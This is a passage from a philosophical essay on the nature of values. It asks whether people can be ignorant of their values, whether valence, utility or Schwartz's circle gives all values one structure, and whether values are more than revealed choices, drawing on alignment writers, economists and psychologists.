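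Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe why they did something, and instead offer whatever explanation seems plausible. This ignorance matters to the opacity thesis only when the hidden cause is something the person cares about. Suppose Nora takes the box of tea at the right-hand end of the shelf because of where it is, but says she liked the label. She is wrong about the cause of her choice, but she hasn't overlooked one of her values, because she doesn't care where on the shelf her tea comes from.

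Psychologists infer "implicit" motives, such as a need for power or achievement, from the stories people make up about pictures, and compare them with what the same people say about themselves in questionnaires. The two correlate only weakly. This may be because people don't know what drives them, because stories and questionnaires measure different things, or because the scores from stories are unreliable. The weak correlation alone doesn't show which. Even if people do have hidden drives, those drives might not be values. A teacher who discovered a hidden need for power, for example, might be horrified and want to be rid of it.

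Robin Hanson takes the more cynical view that the drive is the real value and the horror is for show. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, he thinks most declared values are rationalisations that hide a wish for higher status, even from the people who declare them. Someone who says he wants to save the world may really want the status that comes with it. Scott Alexander has explored the opposite policy of counting only conscious values, which would make the opacity thesis false by definition.

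Whether a person can have a value without knowing it therefore depends largely on how one defines a value. If Frankfurt's second-order desires make something a value, she can, because he allows those desires to be unconscious. It is harder but still possible on Watson's definition, where values are what a person would put forward in a cool and honest moment. Watson noticed that a desire can temporarily colour a person's judgement, so that she thinks its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts. Someone who is rarely cool, or rarely honest with herself, could go for years without stating her values correctly.

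### Finding out what one values

Some AI alignment researchers have argued that people learn about their own values in much the same way they learn about anything else. These researchers begin with how people talk. A man may say that he thought he wanted something but found it dull when he got it. Another may say that he pursued a goal for years and now thinks he was following a social script. Each is saying that he had a false belief about his values, not merely that his urges have changed.

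This is different from ordinary reinforcement, in which rewards change an animal's habits whether or not the animal represents anything. On the researchers' account, the brain contains a map of a person's values, and rewards are evidence for updating it. They illustrate this with a man who tries *escamoles*, a Mexican dish, enjoys it, and concludes that it is good. Then he learns that he is eating ant larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers his opinion. Someone tells him that the dish is healthy, and because he already believes that he values health, his opinion rises again without any new reward. Finally, he reflects that insects disgust people automatically, so his disgust is poor evidence about what he values, and he partly discounts it.

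If rewards merely stamped in likes and dislikes, knowing where the disgust came from should make no difference to how much the man values the dish. But people do discount feelings because of where they came from, which fits the account. It also fits Watson's, on which the man judges that his disgust gives him no reason to avoid the food. The evidence from how people talk is weaker. Someone who says "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer" may mean only that he expected to enjoy it and didn't, or that he did want it and has changed.

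Critics have objected that learning presupposes something to learn. They suggest that desires may just shift as people think and have new experiences, without ever converging on anything that deserves to be called their real values. The researchers concede part of this. They think some parts of a person's map may represent something and others may not, just as someone could have detailed beliefs about where a nonexistent dog is. They don't claim to know what the real values would be. If their account is right, people can be wrong about what they value, which supports the opacity thesis. But the account doesn't explain why people should remain unable to find out what they value, and it doesn't require the rewards to be felt.

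### Values as the agent models them

In *Beyond Algorithmic Equivalence*, Stuart Armstrong suggested nearly the opposite, that we could define an agent's reward as the reward the agent models itself as having. He was looking for a principled way to tell an agent's values from its biases, and his test case was anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to affect people's estimates.

Armstrong suggests that a person's model of herself can be the right account of her values even when it predicts her behaviour wrongly. Suppose Nora sees a random number and then says how much she would pay for a teapot. A high number raises her offer and a low one reduces it. When she predicts what she will offer tomorrow, she considers only how much she likes the teapot, so her prediction is wrong. An observer might treat the number's effect as a strange preference for paying more after seeing high numbers,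 but on Armstrong's view it counts as a bias because her model of herself leaves it out.

In a second version, Nora sometimes knows about the effect, and whenever she does, she arranges not to see the number. This is a better reason to call the effect a bias, because she acts against it as well as leaving it out of her plans. Frankfurt's unwilling addict behaves similarly, and the definition gives a plausible answer for him too, provided he models himself as wanting to be free of the drug.

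On this definition, self-awareness is necessary for having values, because an agent with no model of itself would have no values. That excludes newborns, and probably many animals. The definition also limits how far an agent can be wrong about what it values, since its model of its own reward determines what it values. Some opacity could remain, because an agent might be unable to put its self-model into words, and Armstrong left open how anyone would access it. Turchin and Denkenberger object that most people have nothing like a complete model of their own values. They add that people may not want anyone to extract their values, and may deny that the result is correct.

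The two proposals differ on the man who thought he wanted to be a lawyer. At twenty-five he models himself as wanting a legal career, so on Armstrong's definition he values one. At forty he models himself differently and so has different values. On the other account, he may have been wrong at twenty-five, and the later model may describe more accurately what he valued all along. Armstrong's definition doesn't allow him to discover such a mistake. Yet Armstrong seems to want to allow for it, since Turchin and Denkenberger quote him elsewhere as saying that humans don't know their own values and know them better in retrospect.

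A reader of Armstrong's post raised a related difficulty, using the example of a philosopher who takes heroin and keeps changing his mind about whether it satisfies his real preferences, though the experience of taking it stays the same. One could define his values by the model of his preferences he would settle on after long thought, so his present model could be mistaken. But he might never settle on one, or might settle on a different one depending on where he started. Armstrong replied that whether a drive is a value or a bias is indeterminate in principle, although "we can make some good judgements in practice".

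Self-models may also be systematically wrong. *Why Do I Think I Have Values?*, a short and avowedly speculative forum post, suggests that people model themselves with machinery that evolved for modelling rivals. Overestimating a rival is safer than underestimating one, so by default this machinery models people as pursuing consistent goals efficiently. When people apply it to themselves, they see more order than there is. If this is right, the man's clear ambition at twenty-five could be partly an artefact of how he thinks about people in general. The definition would count that artefact among his values, whereas someone who treats the self-model as a map can call it a mistake and try to correct it.

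Neither proposal fully supports Worley's view that values depend on self-awareness but can be hidden from the agent. If rewards are evidence about values, an agent's values can be hidden from it, but they don't come from its self-awareness. If the self-model settles what the agent values, its values do depend on self-awareness, but much less about them can be hidden from it. Worley could say that self-aware experience produces values through processes the agent isn't aware of, but he would then need to explain what the self-awareness contributes.

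## Whether all values share one simple structure

Nora values her sleep, a monk may value silence, and a bat, if bats value anything, may value a warm roost. According to the structure thesis, these values have the same form even though they differ in content, which is what the agent cares about. Similarly, a loaf and a house have little in common, but each has a price in pounds, so anyone who understands prices can compare them without knowing anything about bread. Worley wants something similar for values. In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, he writes that building a safe AI probably requires a mathematically precise account of their structure, though not necessarily of their content.

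The structure thesis would be false if some values lacked the proposed form, and true but nearly empty if the form were so undemanding that anything would fit it. Worley proposes a scale of valence as the shared form. Economists have long used a ranking of options, and psychologists have found a circle of ten basic values in questionnaire answers.

### Adding up valence

Worley's model in *Values, Valence, and Alignment* starts from the world as a person perceives it. Her brain contains many valence functions, each of which takes the perceived state and returns a number, positive for good and negative for bad. He pictures them as separate control systems, each trying to keep something within bounds. An aggregation function then combines their outputs into one number, and these totals put the states in order. If x is a state of the world, H(x) is that state as the person perceives it, and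 v₁ to vₙ are her valence functions, the simplest version adds them up:

total(x) = v₁(H(x)) + v₂(H(x)) + ... + vₙ(H(x)).

Suppose Nora has only two valence functions, one for thirst and one for worry about her sleep. She prefers x to y if x has the higher total valence.

| | Drinks tea | Drinks water | Drinks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Worry about sleep | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | −1 |

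She prefers water to tea and tea to nothing. If she has slept well all week and her worry about tea shrinks from −2 to −0.5, the total for tea rises to 2.5 and she prefers it to water. The model can therefore represent a conflict between motives and explain why the same person chooses differently on different days.

However, the numbers in the table are invented, and too easily. Suppose an observer knows only that Nora ranks water above tea and tea above drinking nothing. Any three descending numbers will do as totals. If the observer settles on 2, 1 and −1, he can choose any numbers for thirst and then adjust the numbers for worry to reach those totals. He could set thirst at 0 for water, −5 for tea and 12 for nothing, as long as he sets worry at 2, 6 and −13. The totals would be correct, but the numbers for thirst would imply that drinking nothing satisfies Nora's thirst best.

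The same method works for any complete and consistent ranking of a finite number of states, including a company's or a chess program's. As a claim about rankings, the model excludes only circular preferences and pairs of states that the agent can't compare.

The model is much more informative if researchers can measure valence without looking at choices. Worley thinks they can in principle, and that this would turn a philosophical problem into one for neuroscience. He calls his argument a sketch and describes the model as a bet on what neuroscientists will find. He also admits that the model describes a single moment and doesn't cover lasting values, though he wonders whether there are any. The model also assigns a total to every possible state of the world, but no brain could consider more than a tiny fraction of them.

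*Valence & Normativity* proposes that valence is a number the brain attaches to a thought, roughly a weighted average of the valences of the thought's parts. If you imagine a teddy bear on your bed, the valence of the thought depends on how you feel about that bear, teddy bears in general, fuzzy things and things on your bed.

This version seems to have counterexamples. Someone who dreads winter may love the thought that winter is nearly over, even though winter is part of the thought. The post discusses such cases and replies that concepts can be subtler than they look, so "winter nearly over" may have a positive valence of its own. That may be true, but if any combination of parts can count as a new part with its own valence, the claim that valences add up no longer rules anything out.

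The post also compares valence to atoms. All bacteria consist of atoms, but someone who knows this still has most of biology to learn. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't support the structure thesis, because teapots also consist of atoms and don't have the structure of bacteria. Similarly, valence could be an ingredient of every human value without giving those values a common form.

### Whether the brain has a common currency

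Worley takes much of his evidence from *Valence and Value*, a 2018 paper in which Carruthers argues that valence is a single natural kind. Acetaminophen (Tylenol) dulls grief, physical pain and pleasure. Expectations change how intense both pains and pleasures feel, apparently through the same mechanisms, and a moderate pain can feel pleasant to someone who expected worse. Carruthers also describes a single network of brain areas that seems to process every kind of valence. He cites Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher's 2012 work for the idea that signals in this network act as a "common currency", which lets people compare options that have nothing else in common.

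This is reasonable evidence that human pleasures and pains share some machinery, but weaker evidence that the machinery puts everything on one scale. For example, a drug that dulls both grief and pleasure might reduce the intensity of feelings in general without acting specifically on valence.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not normally represent value in a common currency. An animal can learn directly which action to take in which situation, without first giving each option a number. People can also use rules of thumb, such as choosing the cheaper of two brands and ignoring everything else. Nora might reach for water at night out of learned habit, with no total for water in her brain. An observer could still assign totals that fit her choices, so the choices alone wouldn't show whether she was following a habit or comparing totals.

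Carruthers doesn't think valence directly drives everything people do. He notes that goals and intentions belong to a different brain network and can produce behaviour without support from feeling at the time, but he suggests that goals originally come from valence. A reader of Worley's agenda accepted that the brain plausibly computes a single currency, but denied that this currency is what we mean by human values. He thought values belong at a higher level of description, along with tastes, intentions and preferences.

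Carruthers and Worley also disagree about how valence relates to value. Carruthers thinks valence *represents* value, so pain makes something seem bad. He thinks a creature can register badness without having a concept of it, much as infants and many animals can tell about thirty dots from about forty without having the concept of thirty. Worley objects that this explains something simple (valence) in terms of something complicated (value). He thinks the brain constructs values out of valence.

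Worley's objection isn't decisive, because a representation can be simpler than what it represents. An experience of red, for example, is simpler than the surface properties it represents. Similarly, a guidebook can rate every restaurant from one to five stars even though restaurants differ in many respects. So if Carruthers is right, evidence for a single scale of valence would show how brains represent value, but not what form value itself takes.

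### Ranking options

The economists' candidate makes no mention of feeling. An agent's preferences rank the options, and a utility function gives higher numbers to options higher in the ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what an agent's preferences among gambles must be like for the agent to count as maximising expected utility. If A, B and C are any outcomes or gambles, there are four conditions:

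1. Completeness: the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, mixing each with the same chance of C doesn't change that preference.

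The numbers are then fixed apart from the choice of zero and unit. Suppose water has a utility of 1 for Nora and getting nothing has a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between tea for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of water and a one-third chance of nothing, tea has a utility of two-thirds.

This happens to agree with the valence table, where the total for tea is two-thirds of the way from nothing to water. Gambles could therefore test a stronger model than Worley's, one that treats the valence totals as utilities too. If a brain scan gave the totals in the table but Nora demanded a nine-in-ten chance of water before she would give up her tea, the stronger model would be wrong about her.

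The four conditions don't restrict what is valued, so a monk, a company or a zombie could satisfy them. But they are false as a description of people, because experiments have shown that people's choices break them. Worley describes one way this can happen, which is that general preferences, such as liking cake better than biscuits, can form a circle when someone has enough of them. If each preference is limited to a particular moment, the inconsistency disappears, but the preferences are then little help in predicting what the person would choose tomorrow.

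Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, thinks the main problem with the standard model is that it treats a preference as a black box, without explaining what produces it. He considers this much more serious than inconsistency. He describes a task in which children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the treats on the *other* tray. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so get only two, even though they understand the rule. A model based on their choices would imply that they prefer fewer treats. The standard model also doesn't distinguish wanting from liking or explain how a person's values change.

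Sotala's best example concerns new situations. American law used to hold that a landowner controlled everything above his land, however high. Once aeroplanes were invented, this rule would have let every farmer under a flight route sue for trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Someone could have seen that the change would do landowners little harm if they knew why people cared about owning land, but not if they knew only how people had ranked the options before aeroplanes existed.

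Describing the options in more detail can repair the model. Stuart Armstrong suggested treating preferences as partial, covering only the situations a person models, and making them depend on how a situation came about. This persuaded Worley, who had given up on the idea that people have a preference ordering, to return to it. Such repairs make the model fit more people but also make it harder for any behaviour to count against it.

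Sotala's own proposal is more informative. He borrows the distinction between reward and value from reinforcement learning, where the value of a state is the reward an agent can expect from that point on. An organism benefits from grouping situations that lead to similar rewards, and he suggests that human values are concepts that grow out of such groups. As evidence, he cites a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. When it played *Space Invaders*, its internal representations of two different-looking screens could be close together if the screens were similar in value. If this explains how values form, it may also explain how they extend to new cases. But hardly anyone thinks the Atari program felt anything, so this evidence for a common structure does not connect that structure with consciousness.

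### Schwartz's circle

Shalom Schwartz's theory divides human values by content into ten types and arranges them in a circle, so that neighbouring types express similar motives and opposite types conflict. In order around the circle, the types are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, tradition and conformity, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is concern for people one is close to, and universalism extends that concern to everyone and to nature. The circle has two main dimensions. One contrasts openness to change with conservation (preserving order and custom), and the other contrasts self-enhancement with self-transcendence.

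Researchers usually measure these values with a questionnaire. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 values from −1, "opposed to my values", to 7, "of supreme importance". A computer then draws a map that puts two values close together if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) reports that data from 80 countries support the circle. Exceptions include some Brazilian samples, in which hedonism merged with stimulation, or stimulation changed places with benevolence.

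Coelho and colleagues tested whether people also *think* of values in this way. In seven studies, they asked 1,086 participants in the UK and Brazil how similar values are in meaning, rather than how important they are. They then rotated and rescaled each resulting map to match Schwartz's theory as closely as possible, and scored the fit, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Participants | Task | Fit |
|---|---|---|
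| 109 psychology students | compare 16 values with one another | 0.86 |
| 111 people in the UK, 69 in Brazil | compare the ten types with one another | 0.89 (UK), 0.92 (Brazil) |
| 156 psychology students | compare 57 values with the ten types | 0.80 |
| 107 people online | compare 57 values with the four ends of the two dimensions | 0.68 |
| 167 students in the UK, 86 people in Brazil | place 57 values along the two dimensions | 0.73 (UK), 0.72 (Brazil) |
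| 129 people in Britain | sort 57 values into piles | 0.49 |
| 152 people, mostly in Britain | arrange 57 values on a screen | 0.71 |

Every fit was better than chance, but some tasks made a good fit easier. The researchers chose the 16 values in the first study to be well spaced around the circle. In the next four, participants worked with Schwartz's own types or dimensions, and in one of these they first read a summary of his theory. The last two studies are the fairest tests, because people organised all 57 values as they liked.

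In the sorting task, the circle mostly collapsed into one broad contrast between values concerned with other people and values concerned with oneself. Coelho and colleagues suggest this may be because some participants sorted the values into only a few large piles. In the screen task the circle reappeared, but only 90 of the 152 participants (59%) produced an individual map that fitted it better than chance. More educated participants' maps tended to fit it better. Participants also rated how important each value was to them, and the map from those ratings resembled the map of meanings, with a fit of 0.74.

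Coelho and colleagues think the resemblance points to a deep connection between how people understand values and what motivates them. But people might also answer the questionnaires partly by what the words mean, since someone who rates "wealth" highly may feel odd rating "social power" low. Part of the circle would then come from language, and a program trained only on human text might reproduce it.

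Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, looked for Schwartz's circle of values in what people write about their own lives. In their first study, 106 psychology students in New Zealand described a positive experience and a great challenge. A program counted words from a list of 1,068 that earlier researchers had linked to the ten value types. The resulting map was somewhat similar to Schwartz's overall, but the match on each dimension was poor, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46. Achievement and power, which are neighbours in Schwartz's circle, were almost at opposite ends of one dimension. Across the three studies, they found that the structure differed from the predicted one, though a broad contrast between personal and social values was still visible.

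This is only weak evidence against the circle, because the word counts may not have measured the students' values well. On average, students' scores for a value in their stories correlated at only 0.07 with their ratings of that value in a questionnaire. In the second study, where 152 students wrote about seven memories, the figure was 0.12. Asking people about a great challenge also invites words about achievement, whatever they value. But the difference may also arise because the circle describes how people differ from one another better than it describes what motivates a person in a particular situation. Fischer and colleagues cite research in which people who valued power more also tended to value pleasure more, although the two motives did not go together within particular situations.

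Of the three candidates, the circle makes the most definite predictions, and they have held up fairly well across cultures. However, it describes how the things people value relate to one another, not the form of any single value. It also concerns only humans. A species with no family life might have nothing like benevolence, but its values could still have whatever form Worley has in mind.

### Simple form and complicated content

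Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that values are complex seems to contradict the structure thesis. *Complexity of value*, an article he edited, claims that no short program could specify what we would want a powerful AI to bring about. It begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Some of these may also be means to others. Freedom, for instance, often makes people happier. But a powerful enough agent that cared only about happiness would have no use for freedom, because it could fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness. The article concludes that people who object to this outcome don't value freedom only as a means to happiness.

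The complexity claim is that values consist of many independent facts, that no elegant principle generates them all, and that a small error in specifying them can destroy most of what matters. Heylighen retells an example of such an error from Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). An AI with the goal of making people happy might measure happiness by counting smiles, and then fill the universe with tiny smiling faces.

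The argument that no simple principle underlies human values is partly statistical. Almost no long string of symbols has a much shorter description, so by default we should expect a long list of values not to have one either. But this default applies to strings picked at random, and human values are not random. Evolution and upbringing may have produced them by some simpler process, just as a short program can produce the digits of pi, which look patternless. Our reluctance to accept any simple goal today is also limited evidence against one, because we might accept one after more thought.

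Worley's model is compatible with Yudkowsky's view. A telephone directory has a simple form, a name followed by a number, but nobody can compress it into a principle. In Worley's model, all the complexity would be inside the valence functions. This makes the structure thesis easier to defend but less useful. Someone who knows the form of a directory still can't guess the numbers in it, and someone who knows only that Nora's values are sums of valence can't say whether she values sleep.

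De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes a structure that would help with guessing. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that this person would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. More generally, he argues that people value many things for what they expect those things to lead to, so an observer can infer some values from others. For an outcome o that affects outcomes x₁ to xₙ,

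V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + ... + Impact(o, xₙ).

Here V(o) is the total value of o to the person, and r(o) is its intrinsic value, the part that doesn't depend on its effects. The impact of o on x is the expected value of how x turns out if o happens, minus the expected value if o doesn't happen.

De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose having flu has a value of −10 for her and avoiding it a value of 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. The expected value is −0.5 with the vaccine and −2 without it, so the vaccine's impact is 1.5. If the injection has an intrinsic value of −0.3, because it hurts, being vaccinated has a total value of 1.2. If she were already immune to flu, the impact would be 0 and she would have no reason to have the injection. A utility function can represent that Miriam prefers being vaccinated, but not that she prefers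 it *because* she wants to avoid flu.

De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex. This doesn't follow if values are the things people care about for their own sake. The formula explains why Miriam wants the vaccine, given that she dislikes flu, but it doesn't explain r, the intrinsic part, which could be as long and irregular as Frankena's list. We can predict what Macron's cousin thinks about scorpions because we already know that people want to avoid pain. To predict an alien's values, we would first have to find out what it values intrinsically, and we can't get that from the formula.

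### Many standards and no total

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, August 2026) challenges the idea that living things add up their values. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences and traces them to what organisms need to stay alive. Natural selection eliminates organisms that make fatal mistakes, so many have evolved internal mechanisms that reject a bad option before it kills them, as when an animal spits out a bitter berry. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, Heylighen calls these mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they do in advance what natural selection would otherwise do.

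In humans, the selectors range from taste and pain to beliefs and social norms. They work at different scales and are partly independent. Heylighen says the system never combines them into a one-dimensional utility function. He thinks that when they conflict, something like a discussion among them takes place in the brain.

An organism can choose without adding anything up. A bird might flee whenever it sees a hawk, eat if it is hungry and there is no hawk, and otherwise sing. Such a bird follows an order of priority. An observer could give fleeing 3 points, eating 2 and singing 1, and these numbers would fit everything the bird does, but they would not correspond to anything in its brain. Heylighen and Worley both picture a mind as many partly separate control systems, and they could agree about every choice a person makes while still disagreeing about whether the brain computes a sum.

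Heylighen's main argument is that real-world decisions involve too many interacting variables for any physical computer to work out the utility of every outcome. This is a good argument against a complete utility function, and Worley concedes the same limitation in his own model. It is weaker against a rough total that the brain computes only for the few options a person is considering. Heylighen's account would also be stronger if he explained how the discussion among selectors reaches a decision, since one way would be to weigh the selectors on a common scale.

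### What consciousness would have to add

If only conscious, self-aware beings have values, it doesn't follow that their values share a structure, even if all experience has some simple form. For example, every experience might belong to a single point of view, while different beings evaluate things in entirely different ways. The argument also needs the premise that every conscious, self-aware being evaluates things in the same simple way, and that this determines the form of its values.

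If every possible mind's values are supposed to come from adding up valence, Chalmers's Vulcans are a counterexample, because they have goals although nothing feels good or bad to them. One could reply that Vulcans are impossible, that they don't really value anything, or that their judgements count as valence in a thin sense because they rank options. But on that last reply valence would be just a ranking, which a chess program can have too. The evidence for a common currency comes from the brains of humans and other animals, so it can't show what a very different kind of mind would be like.

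A shared structure also doesn't seem to depend on consciousness. Heylighen finds the distinction between good and bad in the simplest cell, whose membrane lets food in and keeps poisons out, and in bacteria that change direction when food becomes scarcer. If this distinction is the structure behind all values, it existed long before anything most people would call self-aware experience.

Worley expects valence to be widespread because his best guess is that it is the signal brains use to correct their prediction errors, and any self-regulating system needs such a signal. But this reason concerns control, and a thermostat also responds to the gap between the temperature it detects and the temperature someone has set. He links valence to consciousness by defining consciousness in terms of nested feedback loops. By that definition, all conscious beings share a simple structure, including the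 steam engine with two governors. If "conscious" means having experiences, the premise about evaluation still needs an argument.

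## Whether values are anything over and above choices

The manager of Nora's supermarket could work out from her receipts that she prefers tea to coffee, without knowing whether she feels anything when she drinks it. Perhaps, then, her values are just patterns in what she chooses. This is easily confused with the weaker claim that her choices are evidence of her values, as footprints are evidence of a fox. Hardly anyone denies the weaker claim. The first is much bolder, because it implies that there is nothing behind her choices for them to be evidence of.

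If values are patterns of choice, a chess program has values, because its choices of moves are highly patterned. The behaviour thesis would also be false, since anyone who knew every choice an agent makes or would make would know all its values. If choices are only evidence of values, an observer could have a complete record of those choices and still be wrong about the agent's values.

### Samuelson's consistency rule

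In the 1930s, economists explained what people bought by the utility, or satisfaction, they got from it. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to drop this psychology and describe consumers using only prices, budgets and purchases. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, economists following Samuelson say she has revealed a preference for A over B. His consistency rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that she then never reveals a preference for B over A.

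Suppose Nora has £9 a week for boxes of tea and packets of biscuits, and the two prices change places after the first week.

| | Price of tea | Price of biscuits | She buys | Cost | She could have bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 1 tea, 4 biscuits | £9 | 4 tea, 1 biscuits | £6 |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 tea, 1 biscuits | £9 | 1 tea, 4 biscuits | £6 |

Nora breaks the rule because each week she passes over a basket that she could easily afford and that she buys in the other week. No fixed ranking of baskets would explain this if she always took the best basket she could afford. Had she bought five teas and two biscuits in the first week, and two teas and five biscuits in the second, her choices would not have conflicted, because each time the other basket would have cost £12, which was more than she could spend.

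The weak axiom compares only two baskets at a time. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened it to rule out longer cycles, such as when a shopper reveals a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. A shopper who obeys the stronger axiom buys as though she were maximising a utility function.

When someone breaks the rule, her receipts don't show why. Nora may have changed her mind between the two weeks, had guests, or taken the higher price as a sign of quality. To decide between these explanations, an economist would have to know something about what she was thinking, which Samuelson had hoped to avoid.

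### Choosing with a mistaken belief

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, gave an example in which someone breaks a consistency rule for a good reason. A polite guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl, but takes nothing when there is only one, because he doesn't want to take the last. His choice between an apple and nothing therefore depends on whether a second apple is available. The choices become consistent if "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are treated as different options, but redescribing options this way makes it harder for any choice to count against the theory.

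Sen also complained that economists use "preference" both for what a person chooses and for what makes her better off. Someone may choose to give up her weekend to look after a neighbour's children and be worse off for it. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, thinks economists should instead use the word for a ranking that takes into account everything the person finds relevant to the choice, including her duties. On his view, this ranking is a state of mind that helps to cause her choices.

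Hausman's main objection to revealed preference theory is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose Nora prefers tea to water but orders water in a café because she wrongly believes the café has run out of tea. An observer can infer her preference from her order only if he knows what she believed, and can infer her belief only if he knows what she prefers.

A related problem is that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. Suppose Nora can walk to the shop for tea or send her flatmate, who may come back with coffee instead. Going herself is worth 1 to her, since she gets tea but has to walk. If he goes, tea is worth 3 and coffee 0. She should send him if she thinks the chance of his buying tea is more than one in three. Her decision depends on how she ranks his two possible purchases, yet she never chooses between them. Hausman points out that game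 theory, the study of decisions that depend on what other people will do, relies on preferences of this kind throughout.

The immediate object of a choice can also differ from what the person cares about. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) gives the example of someone who joins a riot against the government. He shows that he would rather riot than not, which is a truism. But he may not want a change of government, and may have joined only because he thinks it dangerous to stay out.

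Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists can't ignore beliefs completely, but argues that they need beliefs only to say which options a person was choosing between. She calls this concession a limited mentalism. In the café, Nora chose water from a menu that, as far as she knew, had no tea on it, so her order reveals nothing about how she ranks water and tea. Economists can still understand a preference as what someone does or would choose from a given set of options.

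The concession, though minor for an economist, matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to infer values from behaviour alone. On Thoma's account, a man at the next table who orders water because he dislikes tea makes a different choice from Nora, even though their observable behaviour is the same. Hausman adds that what someone *would* choose if she believed she had the choice is already a fact about her mind. That seems right, but it doesn't refute Thoma, because a disposition to choose can depend on a belief.

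Another objection is that preferences can't explain choices if they are nothing but choices. Saying that Nora bought tea because she prefers it would only repeat that she bought it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work by bringing many facts under one pattern, without naming a cause. For example, a single ranking might summarise a thousand of Nora's purchases, revealing a pattern that can't be seen in any one receipt. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, considers three ways of rehabilitating revealed preference theory and rejects them all.

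Even if Thoma and Vredenburgh are right about how to do economics, it doesn't follow that nothing lies behind people's choices. An economist can ignore what lies behind them because it makes no difference to her forecasts, just as an insurer can set premiums without knowing why young drivers crash. The choice-based definition does have the advantage of applying more widely. Francesco Guala has argued that committees, animals and robots can have preferences, understood as dispositions that depend on beliefs, and Hausman grants that his own account covers only human preferences. But when economists say that a committee has a preference, they may mean something less demanding than a value.

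### A bet on the weather

The problem of separating beliefs from preferences can remain even when the person, unlike in the café example, has made no mistake. Suppose someone offers Nora a choice between two free tickets. One pays £10 if it rains tomorrow, and the other pays £10 if it stays dry. She doesn't mind which she gets.

The obvious explanation is that she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. But she may instead think rain is unlikely and have more use for the money if it rains, because she would spend it on a taxi home. Either explanation would make the tickets equally good to her.

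| | Rain as likely as not | Rain unlikely, money worth more in the rain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Value of £10 if it rains | 1 | 3 |
| Value of £10 if it stays dry | 1 | 1 |
| Expected value of the rain ticket | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 |
| Expected value of the dry ticket | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 |

Only the comparison within each column matters, since the units are arbitrary. There are also infinitely many other explanations. If the chance of rain is p, the tickets are equally good if the money is worth (1 − p)/p times as much in the rain as in the dry. If she thinks the chance of rain is 10%, the money must be worth nine times as much in the rain.

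One might hope to settle the matter by offering her more bets. Take any ticket that pays a prize x if it rains and a prize y if it stays dry, and let u(x) and u(y) be what those prizes are worth to her in dry weather. If rain is as likely as not and the weather makes no difference to what a prize is worth, the ticket's expected value is

0.5u(x) + 0.5u(y).

If the chance of rain is 0.25 and every prize is worth three times as much in the rain, it is

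0.25 × 3u(x) + 0.75u(y) = 0.75u(x) + 0.75u(y).

This is always one and a half times the other figure, so the two explanations rank all such tickets in the same order. No choice between these tickets could therefore be evidence for one explanation over the other.

Adding a coin doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. Suppose a third ticket pays £10 if a fair coin lands heads. On the first explanation, it is worth 0.5, the same as the weather tickets. On the second, the £10 is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5 on average, because Nora doesn't know what the weather will be when she gets it. The ticket is therefore worth half of that, 0.75, which is again the same as the weather tickets. An observer who sees her treat all three tickets alike can conclude that she thinks rain is as likely as heads only by assuming that the money is worth the same to her in any weather.

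Leonard Savage made an assumption of this kind when he showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices. The assumption is reasonable for some prizes but plainly wrong for an umbrella. An observer could test it by offering Nora a choice between £10 on a day when it is already pouring and £10 on a day that is certain to be dry. If she takes the wet day, she probably has more use for money in the rain. But this test also assumes that she believes what she sees through the window and that her reasons for wanting money in the rain don't change from one wet day to the next. The observer could also ask her how likely she thinks rain is. Her answer is behaviour too, but it helps only if she understands the question and answers sincerely.

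Choices are still evidence. Nora's indifference shows that she doesn't both think rain is unlikely and have the same use for money in any weather. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for someone who thinks values consist in choices. He can say that when all her choices fit both explanations, there is no fact about which is true, but that is hard to believe because Nora presumably knows whether she expects rain. Otherwise he must accept that there are facts about her beliefs that her choices don't settle, and it would be odd to allow this for beliefs but not for values. Observers who infer an agent's reward function face a further ambiguity, even if they know exactly what the agent believes.

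### People who never show pain

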